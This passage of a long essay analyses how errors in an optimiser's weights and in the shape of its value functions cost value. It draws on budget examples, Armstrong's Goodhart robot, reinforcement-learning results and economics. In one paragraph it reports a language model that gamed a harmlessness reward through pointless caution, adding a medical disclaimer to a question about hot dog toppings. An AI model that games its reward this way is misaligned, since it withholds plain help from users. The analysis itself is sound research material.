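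No weights will make an optimiser choose the even split here, because its weighted total is 25 whatever the weights are, while the better of the two ends always scores at least 50. Das and Dennis argue geometrically that varying the weights reaches every part of a frontier only if the frontier has no inward bend. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on the design of structures, states the converse, that if a frontier has no inward bend, every outcome on it is best for some set of weights.

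A frontier can bend inward along only part of its length. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) illustrates a curve with a dent between two points, A and B. As the weights change, the optimiser's choice moves smoothly to A, jumps across the dent to B, and then moves smoothly again. A real frontier may well have both dented and rounded parts, with the rounded parts keeping the outcome away from the far ends.

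Miettinen and Hakanen (2017), in *Why Use Interactive Multi-Objective Optimization in Chemical Process Design?*, complain that surprisingly few people who use weighted sums seem to know that the method can skip the middle outcomes. An engineer who varies the weights to survey the possible compromises will get a misleading impression of what is available. But if the weighted total is the true objective, skipping the middle outcomes loses nothing, because they are worse. Someone who prefers the even split to either extreme has an objective that is not a weighted sum of these scores, so correcting the weights would not help her.

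### A short list of options

Many choices are between a handful of whole projects, with nothing in between. The frontier is then a scatter of separate points, and every change of mind is a jump. Another version of the robot's world adds two compromise squares to the original ones:

| Probability of the left reward | Best square | Left reward per turn | Right reward per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 62.5% | Far left | 1 | 0 |
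| 50% to 62.5% | Left-leaning compromise | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 37.5% to 50% | Right-leaning compromise | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Below 37.5% | Far right | 0 | 1 |

Each square is the best one over a range of probabilities, so an error that stays within that range doesn't change the robot's choice. If the probability falls from 50.1 to 49.9 per cent, the robot now moves from the left-leaning compromise to the right-leaning one, a much shorter jump than from far left to far right. Adding good compromises to the list gives the scatter of points a rounder outline.

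However, a compromise only matters if it is good enough for the robot to choose. A fifth square that gave 0.55 on both rewards would be the most balanced, and no other square would beat it on both. But the robot would never choose it, because one of the other two compromises always has an expected reward of at least 0.6. *ParetoChat* (2026), which presents a language-model interface for choices of this kind, uses the standard term "unsupported" for such options. They lie below the straight line that joins their neighbours, so no weighting of the two rewards selects them.

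When there are few options, giving a criterion a large weight does not even guarantee that the chosen option scores well on it. Miettinen and Hakanen cite a textbook problem about choosing a spouse from three candidates on five criteria. The decision-maker's weights select the candidate who is worst on the criterion with the largest weight. Being best on several criteria with smaller weights can make up for that, especially if those criteria tend to be positively correlated.

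### What the jump costs

In all four cases a small weight error can move the outcome a long way, but the size of the move does not determine how much value is lost. In the linear city, suppose the true weights are 0.51 for clinics and 0.49 for parks, but the optimiser swaps them. The best outcome gives all 100 units to clinics and is worth 51, while the optimiser gives all 100 to parks, which is worth 49 under the true weights. All the money goes to the wrong service, yet the city loses only 2 out of 51, or 3.9 per cent of the attainable value, with spending nothing counted as zero. The resource-equivalent loss is also 3.9 per cent, because a budget of about 96 spent entirely on clinics would also be worth 49.

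If the true weights are 0.60 and 0.40 and the optimiser uses 0.59 and 0.41, both sets of weights send everything to clinics and the city loses nothing. The next table keeps the error at 0.02 and varies the true weight:

| True clinics weight | Optimiser's clinics weight | Optimiser funds | Attainable value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.505 | 0.485 | Parks | 2.0% |
| 0.510 | 0.490 | Parks | 3.9% |
| 0.515 | 0.495 | Parks | 5.8% |
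| 0.519 | 0.499 | Parks | 7.3% |
| 0.521 | 0.501 | Clinics | 0% |
| 0.600 | 0.580 | Clinics | 0% |

A small error can send the outcome to the opposite extreme only if the weight at which the two extremes tie, here 0.5, lies between the optimiser's weight and the true one. For every 0.01 that the true weight lies above 0.5, funding clinics is worth 2 units more than funding parks, so the loss from choosing parks rises as the true weight moves away from 0.5. Once the true weight is further from 0.5 than the size of the error, the optimiser chooses clinics and the loss drops to zero. The two extremes therefore cannot differ much in value when a small error changes the choice.

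The loss still cannot exceed the error times the shift in scores, but on a flat frontier the shift does not shrink with the error. For the linear city, an error of e can lose at most 200e units of value, so the loss is first-order, meaning that it shrinks only in proportion to the error. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the largest possible loss from 33 per cent of the attainable value to 3.9 per cent. With logarithmic value, the same reduction would cut the loss to about a hundredth of its original size.

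Once the optimiser's weight is on the wrong side of the tie, the loss depends only on how far the true weight is from the tie. If the true clinics weight is 0.51, an optimiser that uses 0.49 and one that uses 0.10 both fund only parks and lose 3.9 per cent.

If each weight is off by no more than a given percentage, adding attributes does not raise the maximum loss. Suppose every weight is within 2 per cent of the truth and costs are equal. A lesser attribute can be mistaken for the best only if its true weight is at least 0.98/1.02, or 96.1 per cent, of the best one's. The city therefore loses at most 3.9 per cent of the attainable value, however many attributes there are. If every weight is within 20 per cent, the maximum loss is 33 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent when value is logarithmic.

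Even slight curvature reduces the loss from a small error. In the city with 950 units already in each service, swapping the weights 0.51 and 0.49 moves 40 units of the new money instead of 100, and the loss is equivalent to 1.6 per cent of the new budget.

How much the robot loses by choosing the wrong square depends on the rewards in each square. Suppose the correct probabilities are 49.9 per cent for left and 50.1 per cent for right, and the robot has them reversed. It would sit in the wrong square and lose 0.002 of expected reward per turn, or 0.4 per cent. If the two compromise squares were available, it would lose 0.0004. In a third version the goals are opposed, so the best square for either reward gives 1.5 on that reward and −0.1 on the other. The robot would then lose 0.0032 per turn from the same mistake, because the rewards in the two squares differ more.

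The difference between a jump in the outcome and a loss of value also appears in the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) repeats the standard result that the best attainable total reward changes smoothly as the individual rewards change. If later rewards count for 1 per cent less with each step, changing every reward by at most ε changes this total by at most 100ε. Xu then proves that the system's behaviour can change abruptly. The proof takes a situation where two actions are tied for best and makes an arbitrarily small change to the rewards that favours one of them. A system that had settled on the other action switches, and a system that chose between the two at random goes from choosing each half the time to always choosing the favoured one. Because the two actions were tied under the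 original rewards, neither change in behaviour loses any value as measured by those rewards.

Xu worries about the jump for another reason. People receive a language model's behaviour itself, and the reward only roughly approximates what they want from it. Two answers may be equally correct while one ignores the user's instructions. If the reward leaves out following instructions, a tiny change to it can switch the model to the worse answer with almost no loss in measured reward. The omission causes the user's loss, though, and the jump only exposes it.

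Closing every park in the city may still seem far worse than a loss of 3.9 per cent. If so, the true value of parks is probably not linear. Under a linear objective with true weights of 0.49 for clinics and 0.51 for parks, the best outcome would be to close every clinic. Anyone who finds that absurd has more reason to doubt that value is linear than to doubt the weights.

### The average over many decisions

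A small error can cause a first-order loss in a decision near a tie, but most decisions are not that close. Suppose a national agency sets the budgets of 1,000 towns, each with 100 units to spend and constant returns. The true weight on clinics is spread evenly across towns between 0.25 and 0.75. The agency sets this weight 0.02 too low in every town.

The agency makes the wrong choice only in towns where the true weight is between 0.50 and 0.52, which is 4 per cent of the range, or about 40 towns. Their losses are spread evenly between 0 and 4 units and average 2. The other towns lose nothing, so the average loss over all the towns is 0.08 units, or about 0.13 per cent of the attainable value. If the agency halves its error, it halves both the number of towns it gets wrong and their average loss, so the overall average falls to a quarter of what it was, 0.02 units.

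In symbols, let p be the density of true weights near the tie, which is 2 here because the weights are spread over a range of 0.5. The chance of crossing the tie is p × e, and the average loss on crossing it is e times the budget, so

average loss = p × e² × budget.

Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues prove the general version for any number of attributes and any set of outcomes with flat sides and corners, such as a triangle or a cube. Mathematicians call such a set a polytope. A linear objective always has an optimum at one of its corners. The possible objectives therefore divide into regions, one for each corner, and at the wall between two regions the two corners are tied. An error of size ε can change the choice only if the true objective lies within a distance of order ε from a wall, and crossing the wall loses an amount of order ε. Places where three or more corners tie are so rare that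 they add only a term of order ε³. The result is

average loss ≈ ½ε² × Σ ∫ p(q) (d·h(q))² / ‖d‖,

where the integral runs along each wall and the sum is over all the walls. Here q is a true objective on the wall, p(q) is how densely the decisions cluster there, d is the jump from one corner to the other, ‖d‖ is its length, and εh(q) is the error. An error that runs parallel to a wall never crosses it, and for such an error d·h is zero.

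To check the formula, they drew two million objectives at random, added errors of various sizes and solved each problem on a triangle, a pentagon and a cube. The formula predicts that the loss grows as the error raised to the power 2. The measured powers were between 1.980 and 2.016, and the fit became worse as the errors grew. They also tested two kinds of price forecasting error on a battery that buys and sells electricity at Californian prices. Both kinds had the same total variance, but one shifted all 24 hourly prices together, while the other raised peak prices and lowered off-peak ones, or the reverse. The second kind is far more likely to change when the battery should charge, because a battery earns money on differences between prices. Using the formula to allocate a fixed number of simulated forecasts reduced the loss by 30.8 per cent compared with dividing them equally.

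The result extends to short lists of options and other problems with whole-number choices. An optimiser with a linear objective can always find a best option at a corner of the convex hull, the smallest polytope containing all the outcomes on the list, so it chooses as if the whole polytope were available.

### When one choice is made once

The average loss is the wrong measure when a single choice decides the outcome. If a city builds either one hospital or one park and will not build again for fifty years, it has no other decisions to offset a mistake, so the first-order limit applies to its loss. In the example, the fact that 960 towns lost nothing does not reduce the loss to the other 40.

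Repeating a decision does not always help. The theorem assumes that the true objectives vary smoothly from case to case and do not cluster near a wall. If all 1,000 towns had a true clinics weight of 0.51, an error of 0.02 would make the agency choose wrongly in every town, and the average loss would be the full 2 units. A city that applies one set of weights to the same two options every year has the same problem, because it is repeating a single decision. But the variation can also come from the options. If prices change from year to year, so does the weight at which the options tie, and a fixed error matters only in years when that weight is close to the true one.

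Someone facing a single choice can still use the formula to calculate an expected loss if her uncertainty about the true weight is spread smoothly over a range. With the same spread as in the towns, an error of 0.02 gives her a 96 per cent chance of losing nothing and a 4 per cent chance of losing up to 4 units, for an expected loss of 0.08. This figure can help her decide whether to seek better weights, but her actual loss could be up to fifty times as large.

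The robot also chooses only once, since it stays in its square for ever, and its weights are the probabilities that each reward is correct. Only one reward in the story is correct. If that is the right-hand one, its true weight is 1 and the robot's weight for it is 0.499. That error of 0.501 is large, and the robot earns nothing by sitting in the left square. It would lose only 0.4 per cent if the left and right rewards really deserved weights of 49.9 and 50.1 per cent.

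## What if the weights are right but the diminishing returns are wrong?

The linear city loses little by closing its parks, because value there is linear. If value had diminishing returns and the optimiser still treated it as linear, closing the parks could be a disaster, and better weights would not prevent it. The loss depends on the curvature of both the true objective and the optimiser's objective.

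### Four combinations

Each curvature can be linear or logarithmic, which gives four cases:

| True value | Optimiser's model | True weights | Optimiser's weights | Spending on clinics and parks | Resource-equivalent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.501 and 0.499 | 50.1 and 49.9 | 0.0002% |
| Linear | Linear | 0.499 and 0.501 | 0.501 and 0.499 | 100 and 0 | 0.4% |
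| Logarithmic | Linear | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.501 and 0.499 | 100 and 0 | 100% |
| Linear | Logarithmic | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 90 and 10 | 8.9% |

If the optimiser has the right curvature, a small weight error loses little value. This is true even in the linear city, where all the money goes to the wrong service.

If the true value of spending is logarithmic but the optimiser treats it as linear, the city loses all the value. The geometric mean, √(x₁x₂), can measure this loss. Its logarithm is the city's logarithmic objective, so it ranks every split in the same way, but it also has a natural zero. An equal split is worth √(50 × 50) = 50, while the linear optimiser's split, 100 for clinics and nothing for parks, is worth √(100 × 0) = 0, the same as having no budget.

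The weight error of 0.001 causes almost none of the loss, because a linear optimiser with perfect weights of 0.6 and 0.4 also gives everything to clinics and loses all the value. No other weights would make it prefer a split of 60 and 40 to both extremes. The ceiling on the loss from a weight error doesn't apply here, because its proof assumes that both objectives use the same value functions.

The loss is total only because parks get nothing. If each service had to receive at least 10, the linear optimiser would spend 90 on clinics and 10 on parks, and with equal true weights the city would lose 40 per cent. If each service already had resources worth 950, giving all the new money to clinics would lose only 2.5 per cent of the new budget.

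In the last row the weights are right, but the optimiser spreads the money when it should concentrate it. It achieves 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10 = 82, while spending everything on clinics would achieve 90. With two attributes, this mistake never loses more than about 17 per cent of the attainable value. Spreading money is still not a safe default, because the loss can be far larger with many attributes. If one attribute has a weight of 0.1 and ninety others have a weight of 0.01 each, the logarithmic optimiser gives the best one only a tenth of the budget and loses 81 per cent of the attainable value.

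### Why over-optimised outcomes look frightening

The robot that chooses between two squares comes from *When Goodharting is optimal*, by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2019). He uses it to ask why people expect a disaster when a powerful system optimises an imperfect objective. He argues that the robot's one-sidedness would be nothing to fear if people's real preferences were linear and some other conditions held. People fear it because they tacitly know that their values have diminishing returns, while the objectives in the problems they work on are linear. Most people, for example, would not consider a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun equivalent to one with both.

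Armstrong makes the same point with two small changes to the world that cancel out, leaving it as good as before. He expects that making both changes a million times larger would typically make the world much worse. At the city's best split of 60 units for clinics and 40 for parks, moving 0.00006 units from clinics to parks makes no noticeable difference, but moving a million times as much closes every clinic.

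On this account, the frightening cases are those where the true values have diminishing returns but the optimiser's model of them does not. The remedy is to add diminishing returns to the model, and even very slight ones help, as in Armstrong's variant where the robot keeps returning to both squares.

How well this serves the less likely goal depends on how close the probabilities are. The robot divides its time so that another turn is worth about the same in either square. If the probabilities are 50.1 and 49.9 per cent, the left square has had only about 6 per cent more turns than the right when the right has had a million. If they are 60 and 40 per cent, the left square has had 1.65 million turns when the right has had 10,000. (Both figures ignore the turns the robot loses in walking.) Slight curvature therefore keeps the robot from giving all its time to one goal when the probabilities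 are nearly tied, but a moderately less likely goal still gets only a tiny share.

Armstrong thinks diminishing returns are only part of the problem. The optimiser must also weigh all the candidate objectives by their probabilities, put them on comparable scales, and include the ideal objective among them without penalising it for being complicated. He considers this last requirement the hardest to meet.

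### When the rate itself is wrong

A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that the exact shape of the diminishing returns might be hard to infer, and that a wrong rate could cause slightly milder versions of the same problems. The city can test this. Suppose true value is logarithmic, so the true γ is 1, and the optimiser has the right weights of 0.6 and 0.4 but the wrong γ:

| Optimiser's γ | Spending on clinics and parks | Resource-equivalent loss |
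|---|---|---|
| Very large | 50 and 50 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 55 and 45 | 0.5% |
| 1 (correct) | 60 and 40 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 69 and 31 | 1.9% |
| 0.2 | 88 and 12 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 98 and 2 | 62% |
| 0 (linear) | 100 and 0 | 100% |

Here the optimiser can be wrong about γ by a factor of two in either direction and lose less than 2 per cent. The objection is right about severe underestimates, which can lose nearly everything, but overestimates tend to lose less. If the true γ were 0.2 and the optimiser used 1, it would lose 4.9 per cent, compared with 23 per cent if the true γ were 1 and it used 0.2.

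The rate of diminishing returns matters more when the weights are further apart. With true weights of 0.9 and 0.1, an optimiser that set γ to 0.5 instead of 1 would lose 12 per cent. With weights of 0.501 and 0.499, γ would have to fall below 0.002 before clinics received 90 per cent of the money. A 50.1 to 49.9 weighting therefore leads to total loss only if the optimiser treats returns as almost constant.

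One way to handle uncertainty about the rate is to average over several candidate value functions. As the same commenter suspected, the slowly diminishing ones dominate the average, because they keep growing after the others have levelled off. Suppose the optimiser gives equal credence to x and ln x as the value of spending x on a service, again with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. When spending is 50, one more unit adds 1 to the linear function and only 0.02 to the logarithmic one. The optimiser therefore spends 98 on clinics and 2 on parks, and loses 60 per cent if value is logarithmic.

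Armstrong replied that the optimiser should renormalise the functions, or rescale them so that the slowly diminishing ones don't dominate. One way is to shrink the linear function until both functions rise by the same amount as spending goes from 10 to 90. The optimiser then spends 71 on clinics and 29 on parks, losing 2.9 per cent if value is logarithmic and 9.6 per cent if it is linear. Without rescaling, it would have lost only 0.6 per cent in the linear case, so protecting against the logarithmic case increases the loss in the linear one. The result also depends on the range chosen, and Armstrong concedes that every standard method of renormalising introduces distortions.

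### Substitutes and complements

The value lost in a corner solution depends on how well more of one good can make up for less of another. Two goods are substitutes if enough of one can make up for having none of the other, as is nearly true of tea and coffee for many people. If no amount can, as with left and right shoes, the goods are complements.

In the city's formula, γ also settles this question. When γ is below 1, a service with no money adds nothing to the total but leaves the other service's contribution intact. When γ is 1 or more, the value of a service falls without limit as its money runs out, and nothing spent elsewhere can compensate. The next table shows the loss when an optimiser gives everything to one of several equally important goods:

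| True γ | Loss with 2 goods | Loss with 10 goods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect substitutes) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 99.99% |
| 1 or more | 100% | 100% |

With n goods and γ below 1, the loss is 1 − n^(−γ/(1−γ)). As γ grows, the objective approaches the minimum of the scores, so extra clinics would not make up for even a slight shortage of parks. The geometric mean lies between that extreme and perfect substitution. Under it, doubling one good makes up for halving the other, but nothing makes up for losing either one completely. Some models of the future's value share this property because they multiply several factors together.

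*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives an example with two goods, happiness and beauty. Each further unit of either takes twice as many resources as the last. The best achievable outcome has about 3.32 units of each, or 6.64 in total. An optimiser that ignores beauty ends up with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. Neth takes true value to be the sum of the two, so this outcome has 64 per cent of the attainable value. If true value were their geometric mean, the same outcome would have no value.

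The difference also determines whether the optimiser improves on the status quo. If the world starts with 2 units of each good, the sum rises from 4 to 4.25, but the geometric mean falls from 2 to 0. Neth argues that single-minded optimisation eventually makes the world worse than it is now if it neglects a feature so important that any outcome with that feature at its minimum is worse than the status quo. Goods valued by their geometric mean meet this condition whenever the status quo contains some of each, because these complements are worth nothing together if either is missing.

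Goods can each have diminishing returns without being complements. In the model in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, an AI agent has a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 variables. It knows five that people care about, and it knows that they also care about 100 of the rest, but not which 100. Returns diminish for every variable, and some "stiff" variables need 40 times as much spending to reach the same level. If the agent maximises the expected average of the variables people care about, it leaves the stiff ones barely above zero, because high scores on the others make up for them.

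If the agent maximises the expected minimum instead, its behaviour depends on how many variables are stiff. When there are few, it mostly neglects them and bets that people care about none of them. When there are 40, people almost certainly care about at least one, so the agent has to raise all 1,005 variables. The two versions differ only in how the scores combine, since the returns on each variable are the same.

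People may not know in advance which of their values combine in this way. In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019), Armstrong notes that people might want only one object of a certain type, or value some objects only in pairs, without having said so. An optimiser that assigns each object a fixed value would get both cases wrong, however accurate the values were.

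### How much the shape matters in practice

In *Use of Piecewise Linear Value Functions in Interactive Multicriteria Decision Support*, Stewart (1993) used simulations to compare methods for choosing from a list of options. He concluded that the analyst needs to model how the value of an extra unit changes, which he did by joining straight segments into a curve. Methods that did this and asked people for exact trade-offs between pairs of criteria were highly robust to errors of judgement. In later simulations, Stewart (1996) found that weighted sums identified the true ranking well if the analyst put enough effort into modelling these curves and the other errors were moderate.

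*Simplified approaches for multicriteria decision making under uncertainty* also reports simulations in which each attribute's value function mattered most. Adding up the attributes hardly changed the ranking, even when the true objective combined them in a more complicated way. This suggests that complements matter less in ordinary decisions than the corner solutions imply.

Two studies also suggest that a straight line is often good enough. Salminen and Lahdelma (2012) varied the shape of the value function in one real decision and many random ones, and found that slight non-linearity usually made no significant difference. Wallenius and colleagues (2012) asked people to choose between pairs of options with two criteria. A linear value function predicted their choices quite well, even though many of the choices were inconsistent with it.

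These findings are compatible with the total losses above, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Suppose the city could choose only splits that give clinics between 55 and 65. A linear optimiser with the right weights would choose 65 and lose about 0.5 per cent. It would lose everything if it could choose any split. A linear model that works well on a list of reasonable options may therefore work badly once an optimiser can search for extreme ones.

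Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, tested diminishing returns on a language model with 2 billion parameters. They trained a baseline on the plain sum of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score. It learned to raise its harmlessness score through pointless caution, in one case adding a medical disclaimer to an answer about hot dog toppings. For the other version, they made harmlessness count double below a threshold and grow only logarithmically above it. Excluding ties, a larger language model judged this version's answers more harmless than the baseline's in 75 per cent of comparisons and more helpful in 52 per cent.

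When the researchers replaced the logarithm above the threshold with a straight line, the win rates against the baseline changed only modestly, to 65 per cent for harmlessness and 60 per cent for helpfulness. The objective was still not linear, because a point of harmlessness below the threshold counted twice as much as a point above it. Most of the benefit may have come from that drop in weight at the threshold. The training also penalised every version for moving far from the original model, which limited how extreme even the baseline could become.

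## When can an error that looks small cost most of the value?

An optimiser with the right attributes and value functions can't lose more than its weight error multiplied by the shift in scores. Still, it is easy to construct cases where a tiny change to an objective ruins the outcome. In such cases, either something other than the weights is wrong, so the limit doesn't apply, or the weight error was larger than it looked.

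### Units and ranges

Suppose a foundation can save up to 100 lives, plant up to a million trees, or divide its money between the two at a constant rate. The true weights are 1 for a life and 0.00001 for a tree, so saving 100 lives is worth 100 and planting a million trees is worth 10. Someone enters 0.001 for a tree instead, which is wrong by only 0.00099. The million trees then score 1,000, so a foundation that maximises the total score plants them all and saves nobody. It gets a true value of 10 instead of 100, a loss of 90 per cent.

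The loss stays below the ceiling, but the ceiling is too high to be reassuring. It equals an error of 0.00099 multiplied by a shift of a million trees, or 990 points, far more than the 90 points that the foundation loses.

Swing weights show how large the error is. The true swings are worth 100 for lives and 10 for trees, so the swing weights are 0.91 and 0.09. The optimiser's swings are worth 100 and 1,000, so its swing weights are 0.09 and 0.91. The weights are reversed, and their ratio is wrong by a factor of 100. Diminishing returns would not help much. If value were logarithmic and the foundation split a budget according to the optimiser's swing weights, the reversal would still be equivalent to losing 85 per cent of the budget.

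The two options tie when a tree's weight is 0.0001, so the optimiser could have overvalued trees almost tenfold without changing its choice.

The same wrong weight can do no damage for years and then lose most of the value when the range grows. If the foundation could plant only 1,000 trees, the optimiser would value them at 1 point in total and save the 100 lives. Once the foundation could plant just over 100,000, the optimiser would choose the trees instead, giving up 100 points of true value for about 1. Ranges can differ this much when a given budget buys far more units of one good than of another.

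Percentages are a partial safeguard because they don't depend on units. The weight on trees is 9,900 per cent too high whether the foundation counts single trees or thousands. But a percentage can exaggerate an error's importance. Doubling the weight of an attribute whose whole range is worth almost nothing will rarely affect the outcome. An analyst therefore needs to know both the percentage error and the swing.

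### Thresholds

Some attributes lose most of their value when they cross a threshold. Suppose a safety rule closes the city's parks if they get less than 40 units of funding. Closed parks still provide some open ground, which is worth as much as spending 1 unit on them. Value is otherwise logarithmic, and the true weights are 0.6 for clinics and 0.4 for parks. The best split is therefore still 60 units for clinics and 40 for parks, which is just enough to keep the parks open.

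A consultant who doesn't know about the rule uses weights of 0.61 and 0.39. She gives 61 units to clinics and 39 to parks, and the parks close. The true total falls from 3.93 to 2.47. If the city knew the rule and used the right weights, it could reach 2.47 with a budget of about 45 units instead of 100, so the resource-equivalent loss is 55 per cent.

For a weight error of 0.01, the ceiling on the loss would be 0.037 here, but the actual loss is about forty times as large. The ceiling doesn't apply because the consultant has the wrong value function for parks. If she knew that her plan would close them, she would reject it even with weights of 0.61 and 0.39. The weight error only determines whether she chooses a plan that closes the parks.

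An optimiser that accounted for the rule would choose 60 and 40 even with the same wrong weights, and would lose nothing. It would close the parks only if its weight on clinics exceeded about 0.88. A threshold that the optimiser accounts for can therefore protect the outcome from weight errors, as the contract for clinics did earlier.

Even with perfect weights, a city can lose its parks if it is wrong about the threshold. If the rule actually closed parks at anything below 40.5 units, a city that believed the limit was 40 would spend 60 on clinics and 40 on parks, and its parks would close. A small overspend on clinics could have the same result. The best plan is right at the limit whenever an optimiser would gain by going further. With a true clinics weight of 0.7, for example, the city would like to spend 70 on clinics, and only the rule would stop it at 60.

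### Errors already present

A small error does little harm at the best outcome because true value is nearly flat there. An optimiser that has already moved away from the best outcome is on a slope, so a further error in the same direction is more expensive. Suppose the loss is ½k times the square of the total error, where k measures how fast the loss grows. If an optimiser with an error of a makes a further error of b, the extra loss is

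½k(a + b)² − ½ka² = kab + ½kb².

If a weight is already wrong by a, a further error of b in the same direction adds kab + kb²/2 to the loss. When b is much smaller than a, this extra loss is roughly proportional to b. With a = 0.10 and b = 0.01, the loss rises from 0.00500k to 0.00605k, an increase 21 times the 0.00005k that an error of 0.01 would cause alone. In a city with logarithmic value and true weights of 0.5 and 0.5, changing the clinics weight from 0.50 to 0.51 costs 0.02 per cent of the budget. Changing it from 0.60 to 0.61 raises the loss from 2.02 to 2.45 per cent.

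This is consistent with the ceiling, which applies to the total error of 0.11. An error that is small compared with the truth can cause much more loss when it adds to a larger error than it would alone, but it could remove most of the value only if the existing error were large. The new error may also offset the existing one. An error of −0.01 would bring the total down to 0.09 and reduce the loss by 19 times what an error of 0.01 causes alone. If both directions are equally likely, the average extra loss is (21 − 19)/2 = 1 times the loss from the error alone, because the first-order part cancels.

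An error that costs each firm little profit can have a large effect on the economy when many firms make it. *A Near-Rational Model of the Business Cycle, with Wage and Price Inertia* (Akerlof and Yellen, 1985) considers firms that leave their prices and wages alone after a change in the money supply. Each firm's price was the best one before the change, so a firm that fails to adjust loses only a second-order amount of profit. But if many firms fail to adjust, a fall in the money supply reduces how much people can buy at the old prices. Output and employment then fall in proportion to the shock, which is a first-order effect.

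That result is about real variables such as output and employment, and a first-order change in output need not cause a first-order change in welfare. If the economy had been producing the best amount, the last unit of output would have been worth just what it cost to make, so producing slightly less would cause only a second-order loss, by the same reasoning as for the city's budget.

The welfare loss becomes first-order when output is already too low. In Mankiw (1985), *Small Menu Costs and Large Business Cycles*, a monopolist charges more than the cost of production, so customers go without goods that they value at more than they cost to make. If demand falls and the firm doesn't change its price, output falls even further below the best level. The firm loses little, because its price was close to the most profitable one, but the public loses an amount proportional to the shock. Mankiw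 calculates that for a 1 per cent contraction, the social gain from adjusting the price is 23 times the firm's gain if the elasticity of demand is ten, and over 200 times if it is two. A firm may therefore refuse to pay even a small "menu cost", the cost of printing new price lists, when doing so would benefit society.

The direction of the shock also matters. When demand rises and prices don't change, output moves closer to the best level and welfare can increase. Ball and Romer (1987), in *Are Prices Too Sticky?*, point out that the first-order gains and losses average to zero over shocks in both directions, leaving only second-order effects for both the firm and society.

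Ball and Romer's model has farmers who each sell a different product and set its price. With parameters that they consider plausible, including a price 25 per cent above marginal cost, their formulas imply that a farmer who ignores a 1 per cent fall in the money supply loses about 0.015 per cent of consumption. If all the farmers ignore it, everyone's welfare falls by about 0.2 per cent. But when Ball and Romer average over rises and falls in the money supply, the social cost of rigid prices is only 1.4 times the private cost. This ratio can grow without limit, but it is large only for a narrow range of parameters. It reaches 72 if prices are double marginal cost and extra work becomes only slightly more unpleasant as people do more of it.

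The gap can be wide even on average if people mistake one another's errors for information. *The Social Cost of Near-Rational Investment* (Hassan and Mertens, 2011) models households that are sometimes slightly too optimistic and sometimes slightly too pessimistic about future productivity. When they are too optimistic, they buy more shares and the price rises. Other households take the higher price as a sign that someone has good news, so they raise their own expectations and push the price up further. The amplified errors make prices less informative for everyone.

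Hassan and Mertens estimate that households' small errors drive about half of the information in their private signals out of share prices. A single household would gain only 0.13 per cent of lifetime consumption by avoiding its own errors, while the errors of all households together cost society 5.31 per cent. Most of this social cost arises because households in the model dislike waiting longer to learn about the future, so the estimate depends heavily on that preference. The model also leaves out any extra information people might gather for themselves if prices became noisier.

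These economic results are all consistent with the ceiling, which limits how much a firm or household loses as measured by its own objective. Most of the harm falls on others, whose welfare that objective leaves out. Even the 5.31 per cent estimate is far less than most of the value.

### Repetition

A loss of 2 per cent may be tolerable once, but it can remove most of the value if it compounds. If a gambler stakes all her wealth in every round and gets 2 per cent less from each than she could have, after 100 rounds she has 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, of the wealth she could have had.

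The betting model in Kelly (1956), *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, shows how a wrong probability can cause such a loss. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and a gambler can bet on it at even money. If she stakes a fraction f of her wealth on heads in each round, her wealth grows at a long-run rate of

G = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

Kelly uses logarithms to base two, which changes only the unit. The rate is highest at f = 0.2, when wealth grows by about 2 per cent per round. Over 100 rounds with 60 heads, it grows to about 7.5 times the starting sum. A gambler who thinks the coin is fair sees no reason to bet, so she ends with the sum she started with, about 13 per cent of what she would have had by betting at f = 0.2.

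Staking 20 per cent on heads and holding the rest gives the same result as splitting all the money 60 to 40 between heads and tails, and holding everything gives the same result as splitting it equally. The loss per round is therefore 0.020, the same as in the city.

The ceiling still holds if the score is the logarithm of final wealth. On that scale it allows a loss of 0.0405 per round, or 4.05 over 100 rounds, and the actual loss is 2.01. The weight error in each round is the same as before, but 100 rounds make the shift in scores a hundred times as large. Whether an error is small therefore depends on how many times it will compound. Because the loss in each round is proportional to the square of the error, an error a tenth the size takes about a hundred times as many rounds to cause the same loss. If the gambler had thought the chance of heads was 0.59, she would have lost only about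 2 per cent of the attainable wealth after 100 rounds, but nearly 90 per cent after 10,000.

Errors that vary from round to round do not cancel out. If the gambler overestimates the chance of heads in one round and underestimates it in the next, her growth rate is lower than it could be in both. Her results also depend on luck, though. With 55 heads instead of 60, the gambler who bets correctly would end up with slightly less than she started with, and so less than the one who never bets.

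The 13 per cent also describes typical wealth, not the average over possible runs of luck. To maximise average wealth, she would bet everything on heads every time. This would multiply her average wealth by about 83 million over 100 rounds, but only because of a tiny chance of winning every bet. Otherwise she would have nothing. Kelly assumes that the gambler maximises the growth rate. He says the reason is that logarithms of wealth add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them, and that it has nothing to do with how she values money.

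The compounding depends on reinvestment, which Kelly lists as an essential requirement of his theory. He gives the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. That gambler should bet the whole dollar on the event with the highest expected return. With the biased coin, he would get back $1.20 a week on average. If he wrongly thought the coin was fair and kept the dollar each week, he would end up with a sixth less than he could have had, whether after one week or 100.

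The proportion lost also stays small when an error is repeated across independent choices. If a city wastes 2 per cent of its budget every year, and its spending doesn't affect later budgets, it will have wasted 2 per cent of the money after a century. If each year's budget instead depended on how well the city had invested the previous one, the same yearly mistake could leave it after a century with 13 per cent of the budget it could have had.

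### Means treated as ends

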